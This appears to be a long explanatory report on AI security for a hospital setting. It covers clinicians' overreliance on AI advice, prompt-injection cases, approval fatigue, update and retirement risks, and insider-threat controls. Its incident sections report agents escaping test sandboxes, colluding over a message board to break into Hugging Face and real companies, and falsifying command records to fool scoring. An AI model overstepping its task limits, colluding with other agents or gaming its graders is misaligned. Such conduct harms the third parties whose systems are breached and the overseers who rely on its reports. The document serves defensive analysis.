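Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this remedy on 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

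In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the system then gave a wrong one. The physicians abandoned their answer in 17 of these. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong advice, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Apparent support also made them more willing to adopt correct advice, which they did in 76.9% of cases with it and 34% without it.

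The experiment doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because a physician who already found the advice convincing may have judged its sources generously. It may also understate overreliance in a busy clinic, where physicians don't have to write down their own answer before seeing the system's.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that incorrect AI advice worsens physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each received six written cases with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other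 group scored 84.9%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. An assistant that is wrong half the time is also much worse than one a hospital would buy, though people may watch a more reliable assistant less closely.

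Effort also affects reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a radiologist can accept a ranking with one click but needs five to change it, the hospital should expect some wrong rankings to stand, whether the system made a mistake or an attacker altered them.

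### Attacks and misuse through ordinary access

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can confuse the two. The attacker may never access the system directly. Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer support ticket that asks for help with a fault and includes a request to collect internal logs and upload them to an outside address. An agent that reads the ticket may treat the request as part of its task.

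The term "lethal trifecta" refers to the three conditions that together let an injected instruction steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. A hospital could let one assistant read outside email without access to patients' records, and let another read the records but not send anything out. An injected instruction could still cause other damage, such as deleting appointments.

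Filters and better training can make models harder to fool, but it is hard to tell by how much. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with its automatic checks on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% with full access and no review.

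By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the success rate below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 attempts, and the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against an older Anthropic model. A real attacker could keep trying new wording on the current model.

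Other attackers query the system themselves. They may try to extract private text from connected files or from training data the model has memorized, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, as researchers did with the credit-scoring system. The hospital can limit the number of queries per account and show clinics a place in the queue instead of an exact score, which reveals less about the model. The limit will sometimes stop an honest researcher who wants to rerun 5,000 old scans, so users need a way to request an exception. Errico and colleagues add that rate limits may fail with agents, because one request can set off actions in several services.

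Someone with valid access can misuse a system without any trick. A patient who logs in to the hospital's chatbot could have it write polite, accurate payment reminders in the hospital's style, then send them to other patients with his own bank details. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats end users as a separate class of attacker because they have already passed the login and other outer defences. The remaining controls are checks on inputs and outputs and limits on what the system may do. Even those may not help here, because each reminder looks harmless. The hospital could at least use a log that ties requests to accounts to see that one patient had asked for 300 reminders.

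### One leaked file, three causes

Suppose the hospital gives its staff an assistant that reads and sends email, and the assistant sends a list of patients and their diagnoses to an outsider. This could have happened in at least three ways.

- A nurse asks the assistant to send the list to Anna in billing and picks the wrong Anna, who works for a supplier.
- An administrator means to let the assistant read a folder of public leaflets but gives it the whole shared drive. A clinic in another town emails to ask for "the referral list", meaning the departments that accept referrals, and the assistant replies with the list of patients referred that month.
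- An attacker emails a doctor a conference invitation containing hidden instructions to find the newest patient list and send it to an outside address. The doctor asks for a summary of her inbox, and the assistant follows the instructions.

| Control | Nurse's slip | Administrator's error | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | Stops it if she reads the address | Stops it only if someone reviews automatic replies | May stop it, if the doctor questions an email she never asked for |
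| Narrower permissions | No, because she needs the list for her work | Stops it | Stops it if the assistant can't open patient files while reading outside email |
| Input filtering | No | No | Sometimes stops it |
| Output check | Stops it if the check recognises patient data going outside | Stops it on the same condition | Often stops it, unless the data leaves in disguise |

Input filtering does not address the first two causes because the nurse's and the clinic's requests are both legitimate. Filtering out the injected instruction is difficult because the filter has to recognise hostile intent in ordinary sentences, which the attacker can reword.

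Narrowing permissions directly corrects the administrator's error and also limits what an injected instruction can reach. It wouldn't prevent the nurse's leak, because the nurse needs the file for work. A rule against sending any attachment outside the hospital would stop all three leaks, but it would also stop doctors from sending referrals to other clinics.

The output check examines what is being sent and where, so it can work whatever the cause of the leak. It will have difficulty catching the nurse's email if the hospital regularly sends patient data to that supplier. An attacker can also try to evade it by having the assistant encode the list or split it across several messages, which would not happen by mistake. The check itself can also fail, as the Copilot fault shows. If the hospital can afford only two of the four controls, it would do best with narrower permissions and an output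 check. It could then reserve confirmation for the few messages where a person is likely to notice a problem.

### Why people approve without reading

A confirmation step works well for slips because the person already knows the right answer. The nurse meant to email Anna in billing, so a box that shows the supplier's address gives her a chance to notice the wrong recipient. The doctor whose assistant read hidden instructions has a harder task because she has to work out why it is trying to send an email at all.

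Both will pay less attention to the box if it appears too often. Suppose the nurse confirms 40 emails a shift, works 250 shifts a year and picks a wrong address once in 10,000 emails. She will click "yes" for about a year before "no" is the right answer. If the box appears only when patient data is being sent outside the organisation, perhaps twice a shift, she will see 500 boxes a year, and one of them will be for the same mistake.

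Anthropic measured how well people catch a bad request among routine ones. An outside vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task with the company's agent and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Habit could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because they weren't working on their own projects. The result also favours a product that Anthropic was about to make the default, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to nurses reading email addresses, which are much easier to judge than commands.

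People would add little as a second layer behind that checker. Of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, the testers caught only 6, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if the two had failed independently, so people and software tended to miss the same commands. In a separate exercise with artificial attacks, the checker still missed 7% after improvements, and Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

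In everyday use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The comparison with plans is more informative. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission request often shows a single line of code.

Interviews and surveys suggest that people know they approve too readily. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action that a programming agent might ask to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking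 closely. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Warnings may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, and it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who compared code line by line before and after a change were more careful with several kinds of risky action, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check.

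Even careful users can approve a harmful action when the approval prompt is vague. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off the prompts altogether. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking command that would run a script whose contents they couldn't see.

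Asking users to approve fewer of an AI agent's actions doesn't guarantee that they will make better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action let through 40% of the seven. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged, and let through 46%.

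The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about the excessive actions, they approved 67%. The session was too short to measure habit and nobody attacked the assistant, but the result suggests that "ask" is a weak rule when people find most requests reasonable. For the patient list, "never send to an address outside the approved clinics" would be safer.

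Running an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can work without affecting anything outside, can reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut its agent's prompts by 84%, but adds that a sandbox protects only if someone has configured it correctly. The administrator who shared the whole drive could make a similar mistake with the sandbox, and no prompt would reveal it.

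### Updates that spread a fault or an attack

An update can undo all this work. Batzolis and colleagues separate updates from first installation because organisations check the two differently. A hospital may spend months testing a system before buying it, then accept every later version automatically. Even with a valid signature, an update can bring every customer a mistake by one of the supplier's programmers, or malicious code from an intruder who has taken over the supplier's update channel.

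A trusted supplier can also turn hostile. Errico and colleagues describe "rugpull" attacks, in which someone publishes a useful tool, waits for people to adopt it and then changes what it does. They also report an unofficial tool for the Postmark email service that secretly gave attackers a copy of every message it sent. The emails arrived as usual, so users had little reason to look for a problem.

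Even a well-meant update can make a customer's threat model wrong. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent started new sessions on several plans with the automatic checker on, unless the customer had already chosen another setting. The company had evidence that this was safer, but a customer who had written "a person approves every command" in a risk assessment would have had to revise it. Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had changed its automatic review shortly after the comparison of injection attacks, which could alter the results.

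The hospital can install each update on one machine first and replay a fixed set of scans and emails before installing it on the others. This catches many ordinary faults, but it may miss malicious code that waits for a certain date, like the agent backdoor that became active in 2026. The hospital should therefore also record what the new version connects to and be able to restore the old one quickly. If the update repairs a security hole, attackers can study the repair to find the hole and exploit it while the hospital is still testing, so urgent security fixes should get a shorter trial than new features.

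### Retirement

Most guidance covers little of what happens after the hospital replaces the X-ray system. Batzolis and colleagues compared twelve earlier frameworks and studies, and credit only those of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and ETSI, a European standards body, with covering a system's whole life, including its retirement. Batzolis and colleagues name three dangers of retirement in a single sentence, without cases or measurements, so it is hard to say how often any of them leads to harm. All three are plausible because they resemble problems that occur earlier in a system's life.

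Access keys may stay valid after a system is retired. A forgotten script at an outlying clinic could keep sending scans to the old server every night, with nobody reading the results. A former contractor could use the same key to look for anything else it opens, and is less likely to be noticed because nobody monitors a system that is officially switched off. Cancelling every key on the system's last day addresses both problems, and the resulting errors help staff find forgotten scripts.

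Someone else may claim the name of a retired model. If the hospital had published its model in a public library and later deleted the account, a stranger might be able to register the same name and upload a different file. A program that still loads the model by name would then load the stranger's file, much as an old image list can point to a web address with a new owner. To prevent this, the hospital can keep the account open but empty. The program's owner can also have the program check the file's hash and load only the original.

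Old weights may also contain recoverable data. Deleting patients' scans from the training database doesn't remove what the model memorised from them, and copies of the weights may remain on backup disks, test machines and developers' laptops. An employee who sells one of those laptops without wiping it can expose the same information as a thief who steals it. The hospital needs a record of every copy so that it can destroy them all.

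But if the hospital destroyed every copy of the model, it would be unable to answer a patient who asks, two years later, why the system put her scan at the back of the queue. Rerunning the scan requires the exact model and settings in use that day. The hospital could keep one encrypted copy off the network, limit access to a few named people and set a date for deleting it.

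## Harm caused by AI agents without a human attacker

Suppose the hospital has an AI agent write a monthly report on waiting times, and an administrator forgets to give it access to a file it needs. A simpler program would stop with an error message, but the agent may look for another copy of the file, try a password it finds in an old script and end up in the payroll system. Nobody meant any harm, so this isn't an attack in the usual sense. The administrator made an error, but a missing permission should only have delayed the report.

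NIST's 2012 list of threat sources doesn't classify this kind of harm well. Its category for human error covers administrators but not AI agents. Structural failure doesn't fit either when an agent causes harm by pursuing its task too persistently, because nothing has broken down.

An assessor who treats the agent's conduct as a random slip will underestimate how often it does harm. Suppose 200 routes lead towards the payroll system and somebody has left one of them open. A clerk who strays onto one route at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it open. An agent that tries 50 different routes has a 25% chance of finding the open one. If ten agents do this independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 94%. If one succeeds and can leave notes for the others, all ten can then use the open route.

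The risk also depends on the task. An agent with an easy task has little reason to look for other ways to complete it, so a year of routine work without trouble is weak evidence of what the agent will do when a task is impossible.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the public library of models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face published a technical account of the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August, describe what happened on OpenAI's side. For the METR investigation, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

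The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access, though agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. OpenAI also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

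OpenAI's staff had made several errors by then, the first of which was to assign tasks without realising they were impossible. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach, so it tried to get out through the package service. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, helped by notes that agents left one another there. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

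On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new runs the login that agents had been sharing, and resumed testing on 7 July. Leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how important the message board was. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

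The agents later used another previously unknown flaw, much as a human attacker tries a new route when a control blocks the old one. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were both open, so rebuilding the service erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning that agents had written during one of the training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

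The agents' next actions went far beyond any of these errors. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of its infrastructure to having administrator access in several clusters of machines.

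Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. But METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scoring program to check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

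The models may have had no malicious intent, as OpenAI said, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the instructions restricted each agent to one weakness in one program, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

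The agents' messages to each other had an effect somewhat like prompt injection, although no attacker had written them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents had little time left, others pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that might help the rest. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this behavior.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' commands. These were all apparently small trials, and their purpose was to fool the scoring program. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people. One was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent had labelled as diagnostics.

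METR's account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The broad sequence of events doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI chose the period under investigation.

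The conditions behind what OpenAI calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" were less rare than this suggests. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI had trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving notes since May. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join when OpenAI let them work for longer.

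The main missing control was a barrier that would contain the agents even if they took over the package service. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, so it wasn't watching these tests in the same way. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the people who received the June alert let the run continue.

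The governance changes also address that decision. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour its staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The company now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an analysis by a security consultancy, adds that OpenAI's account does not settle which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

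### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the breach. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

The runs used exercises from the security company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a flag. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

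The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target in four runs and found a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually wrote that the system was real, and it carried on.
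- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
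- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that average would be a poor forecast. Four of the six came from a single exercise, in which one model met the same obstacle each time and ended up at the same company. The rate for runs with an unreachable target and an open connection is probably much higher than that average.

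Testing the internet connection before the first run would have exposed the problem, and live monitoring would at least have shortened it. The earliest breach happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

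Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company announced at the end of August that it would resume them with changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools. In a later assessment, which covers a fourth incident, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". *Misalignment* means a model acts against its developers' intentions because of what it has learned to pursue. Anthropic has since added a test in which the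 exercise is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution.

The two judgements can be reconciled. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after writing that its target was real.

### Three ways to classify the agent

Some people treat an agent as faulty software and look for the cause among those who built and configured it. Others treat a capable model as a possible insider and design controls as if it were hostile. Google DeepMind took another approach in 2025, when it divided AI risks into four categories:

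- *misuse*, in which a user has the system do harm that its developer didn't want;
- *misalignment*, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend;
- *mistakes*, in which the system does harm without recognising that it will;
- *structural risks*, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

A mistake in this scheme belongs to the AI system, whereas an error, in the sense used for threat models, belongs to a person. Applied to the two cases, the three approaches lead to different advice:

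| Approach | Advice for OpenAI's tests | Advice for Anthropic's tests | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software | Remove impossible tasks; repair the package service; act on alerts | Check the connection; agree in writing who controls it | Those who trained, configured and supervised the agents |
| Possible insider | Give each agent its own login and an isolated copy of the packages; assume that one barrier will fail | Block all outside traffic by default, whatever the partner says | The organisation that gave the agent access, much like an employer |
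| Separate categories | Stop rewarding cheating; test groups of agents; monitor their reasoning | Tell the model the truth about its surroundings; test what it does when it finds a real target | Not settled by the category |

Treating the agent as faulty software works well for Anthropic's incidents. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented all three with one successful check of the connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly says that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Some of OpenAI's evidence also supports this approach, because it shows that configuration affects how agents behave. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

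The approach is weaker on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found, but agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt service came online. Unlike a program with an ordinary bug, an agent can respond to a fix by looking for another flaw. A list of known faults couldn't have included flaws that the agents were the first to find.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions it.

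The insider approach copes better with unknown flaws, and it lets assessors assume that a model is hostile without believing that it wants to do harm. Under NIST's method for rating adversaries, an assessor might have rated OpenAI's agents high for capability but very low for intent and targeting, since they had no grievance against Hugging Face and nobody had told them to attack it. Under NIST's guidance, those low ratings would have been a reason not to expect an attack. An assessor who assumes hostility instead bases the forecast on what the agents could do and what they could reach.

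OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls, on the assumption that models may find new flaws and attack the controls themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of its models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

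The comparison with an insider can mislead incident investigators, who tend to look for secrecy and a motive. OpenAI's researchers told METR that a search for severe deception, still under way, had found nothing notable in the transcripts of agents that had broken into another company. The comparison also fits Anthropic's models poorly for the part of each run in which they wrote that everything was simulated. A model that attacks a real system because it was told the exercise was simulated isn't a malicious insider, and clearer instructions would take less effort than stronger containment. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope.

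Describing a model as hostile can also draw attention away from the decisions of staff and managers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on signs that the company missed or didn't act on. Several of these mattered regardless of what the agents wanted. For example, an unauthorised route to the internet is a reason to stop a test, whatever is using it.

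Google DeepMind's categories separate cases that the other approaches group together. The Hugging Face attack is mostly misalignment, because agents wrote that it was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The pressure they put on one another resembles a structural risk, but that category doesn't fit well because OpenAI alone could have prevented the attack. Anthropic's incidents fall into different categories even though they involved the same misconfiguration. The research model made a mistake and stopped when it recognised the mistake, while Opus 4.7's behaviour began as a mistake and became misalignment during the run.

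Mythos 5 is harder to classify as a case of mistake or misalignment. If its written reasoning is a fair guide, it believed it was in a simulation, so publishing the package was a mistake. But it had already considered the correct explanation and argued itself out of it, reaching a conclusion that allowed it to continue. The congressional letter treats this as a danger in itself. If a model can reason its way to whatever belief permits the next step, telling a mistake from misalignment requires knowing whether the belief was honest, and nobody has a reliable way to check.

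The four categories also leave out the on-call staff who let the June run continue and the companies that misunderstood each other. A threat model that used only this scheme would need a separate entry for human error, linked to the agent's conduct, since each made the other more dangerous. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI came to a similar conclusion and described the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

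The hospital would do best to choose controls on the assumption that its agent will search for any open route, even though such controls will sometimes block useful work. When something goes wrong, the hospital should still ask who gave the agent its task, access and instructions, because only those people can explain their decisions or put things right. A threat model entry for the reporting agent might read "agent can't complete its task and looks for another way to the data", with the forgotten permission as a contributing error. The team can test that entry by deliberately removing a file and recording what the agent tries.

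Investigators need to run a similar experiment on real incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data. With that access, an investigator could repeat a run, tell the model plainly that the target is real, and see whether it stops. METR couldn't do this with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already encrypted it and locked it away to contain the risk.

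## Controls for honest mistakes and for hostile insiders

People label the data, approve the training runs, decide what an AI agent may access and respond to alarms. Anyone with authorised access for such work is an *insider*, whether or not they mean well. The hospital has to trust several dozen insiders with its X-ray system. Some of them will make mistakes this year, and one of them might try to do harm, though that is much less likely.

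If the hospital dismisses the technician who installed the old model file, it may gain very little. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) argues that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, and that the best people often make the worst errors. On that view, the next technician will eventually make the same mistake, because the two files still have almost the same name. Dismissing a saboteur removes the person who intends harm, provided that the hospital also closes his account. Controls on error therefore mostly change the work, while controls on hostile insiders mostly concern who does it and what they could get away with.

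### Four kinds of honest mistake

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, divided errors into failures of execution and failures of planning in *Understanding adverse events* (1995). In a slip or a lapse, the person has the right plan but does something else or forgets a step. In what Reason calls a *mistake*, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan was wrong. He treats both kinds of error as problems in handling information, and *violations*, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule, as problems of motivation.

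*A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses "mistake" for nearly the opposite. It defines a mistake as a wrong action by someone who knows the correct procedure, and an error as one by someone who doesn't. A third usage comes from medicine, where the US Institute of Medicine put both slips and wrong plans under "error", according to *What do family physicians consider an error?*. If a hospital added its safety team's count of "mistakes" to its security team's count, it could be combining different kinds of actions.

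It is easier to let "mistake" keep its everyday meaning, which is any honest error, and to name the kinds in plain words:

| Plain term | At the hospital | Reason's term | Carnegie Mellon term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A technician who knows the right file clicks the one below it | Slip | Mistake |
| Forgotten step | An administrator doesn't close a contractor's account | Lapse | Omission |
| Wrong plan | A new developer stores "urgent" as 0 because her last employer did | Mistake | Error |
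| Shortcut | Radiologists share a password to save time | Violation | None |

Different kinds of human error call for different remedies. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, advises that training can't eliminate slips or forgotten steps, which happen to well-trained people during familiar tasks that need little concentration. If a technician knows which model file to install but selects another by accident, a course on choosing the right file wouldn't have helped. Better design can make such errors rarer. Training does help when the error is a wrong plan.

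Cebula and Young's taxonomy has no category for shortcuts. It defines "inadvertent" acts as unintentional and "deliberate" acts as involving an intent to do harm, but a radiologist who shares her password intends the act and not the harm. HSE describes such rule-breaking as usually well meant and rarely sabotage, yet a security team with only these two categories may class her with saboteurs.

### Hostile acts and failures to act

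The deliberate acts in the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy are fraud, sabotage, theft and vandalism. A developer who trains on the test scans to earn a bonus commits fraud, since he benefits at the hospital's expense. A saboteur relabels selected scans, a thief copies the model's weights, and a vandal deletes whatever he can access on his last day. The hospital will notice the vandalism quickly, but accuracy tests won't expose the thief because he wants the system to keep working normally.

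Cebula and Young add a third group, *inaction*, in which someone fails to act because they lack the skill or guidance, don't know that action is needed, or because the right person isn't available. This differs from a forgotten step, where the person knew what to do. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the June test run continue are a fair example, because they had the alert but apparently didn't understand it.

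OpenAI's new escalation rules should supply the missing guidance. The company's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert is probably more useful, because it works even when nobody on duty understands the alert.

### Three groups of controls

The table groups controls on people according to whom they mainly work against. The last column gives the nearest entry in the current revision of NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

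| Mainly against | Control | Why it works | Nearest NIST control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Training | Replaces a wrong plan with a right one | AT-3 |
| Error | Checklists | Prompt a step that a busy person would forget | SA-8(29), on documented procedures |
| Error | Safe defaults | If nobody does anything, the system stays closed | SA-8(23) |
| Error | Rest and staffing | Tired, hurried people slip more | SA-2, on resources, loosely |
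| Error | Blame-free reporting | Shows where the same slip keeps happening | IR-6, which covers reporting but not blame |
| Hostile insiders | Vetting | Keeps some risky people out | PS-3; SA-21 for developers |
| Hostile insiders | Separation of duties | One person can't both do harm and hide it | AC-5 |
| Hostile insiders | Covert monitoring | The insider can't tell what will give him away | SI-4 |
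| Hostile insiders | Sanctions | Raise the price of a deliberate act | PS-8 |
| Both | Least privilege | Limits what any one account can damage | AC-6 |
| Both | Two-person approval | A second person can refuse | AC-3(2) |
| Logs that nobody can alter: both | Protected records | Show what happened, whatever people remember or claim | AU-9 |
| Both | Tested backups | Undo the damage, whoever did it | CP-9 |

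Most controls on error do little against a saboteur. He has already been trained, he will complete the checklist, and being well rested makes him more careful. For slips and forgotten steps, *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, recommends checklists, independent cross-checks of critical tasks, fewer interruptions and enough time to finish.

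Reason counts fatigue, understaffing and time pressure among *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that designers' and managers' decisions create in a system. They can remain for years before someone's slip combines with one to cause an accident. He compares slips to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many you swat, and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. Managers can find latent conditions in advance, but particular slips are hard to foresee. A hostile insider can exploit the same conditions. If a night shift is staffed by one exhausted technician, she is more likely to load the wrong file by mistake, and nobody is there to notice if a technician on that shift tampers with one deliberately.

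Vetting is weak on its own because hostile insiders are rare. If one applicant in 1,000 would sabotage the system, and screening catches half of them but also flags 2% of honest applicants, it will flag about 40 honest applicants for each saboteur it catches. Screening also can't detect a grievance that someone develops after joining.

Separation of duties is meant to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", according to the NIST text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, which adds that the staff who administer access shouldn't also administer audits. At the hospital, whoever grants access to the label database shouldn't run the log that shows who used it. But splitting a job creates hand-offs, and Cebula and Young list bad hand-offs among the causes of failed processes, so a control on sabotage can lead to more honest mistakes.

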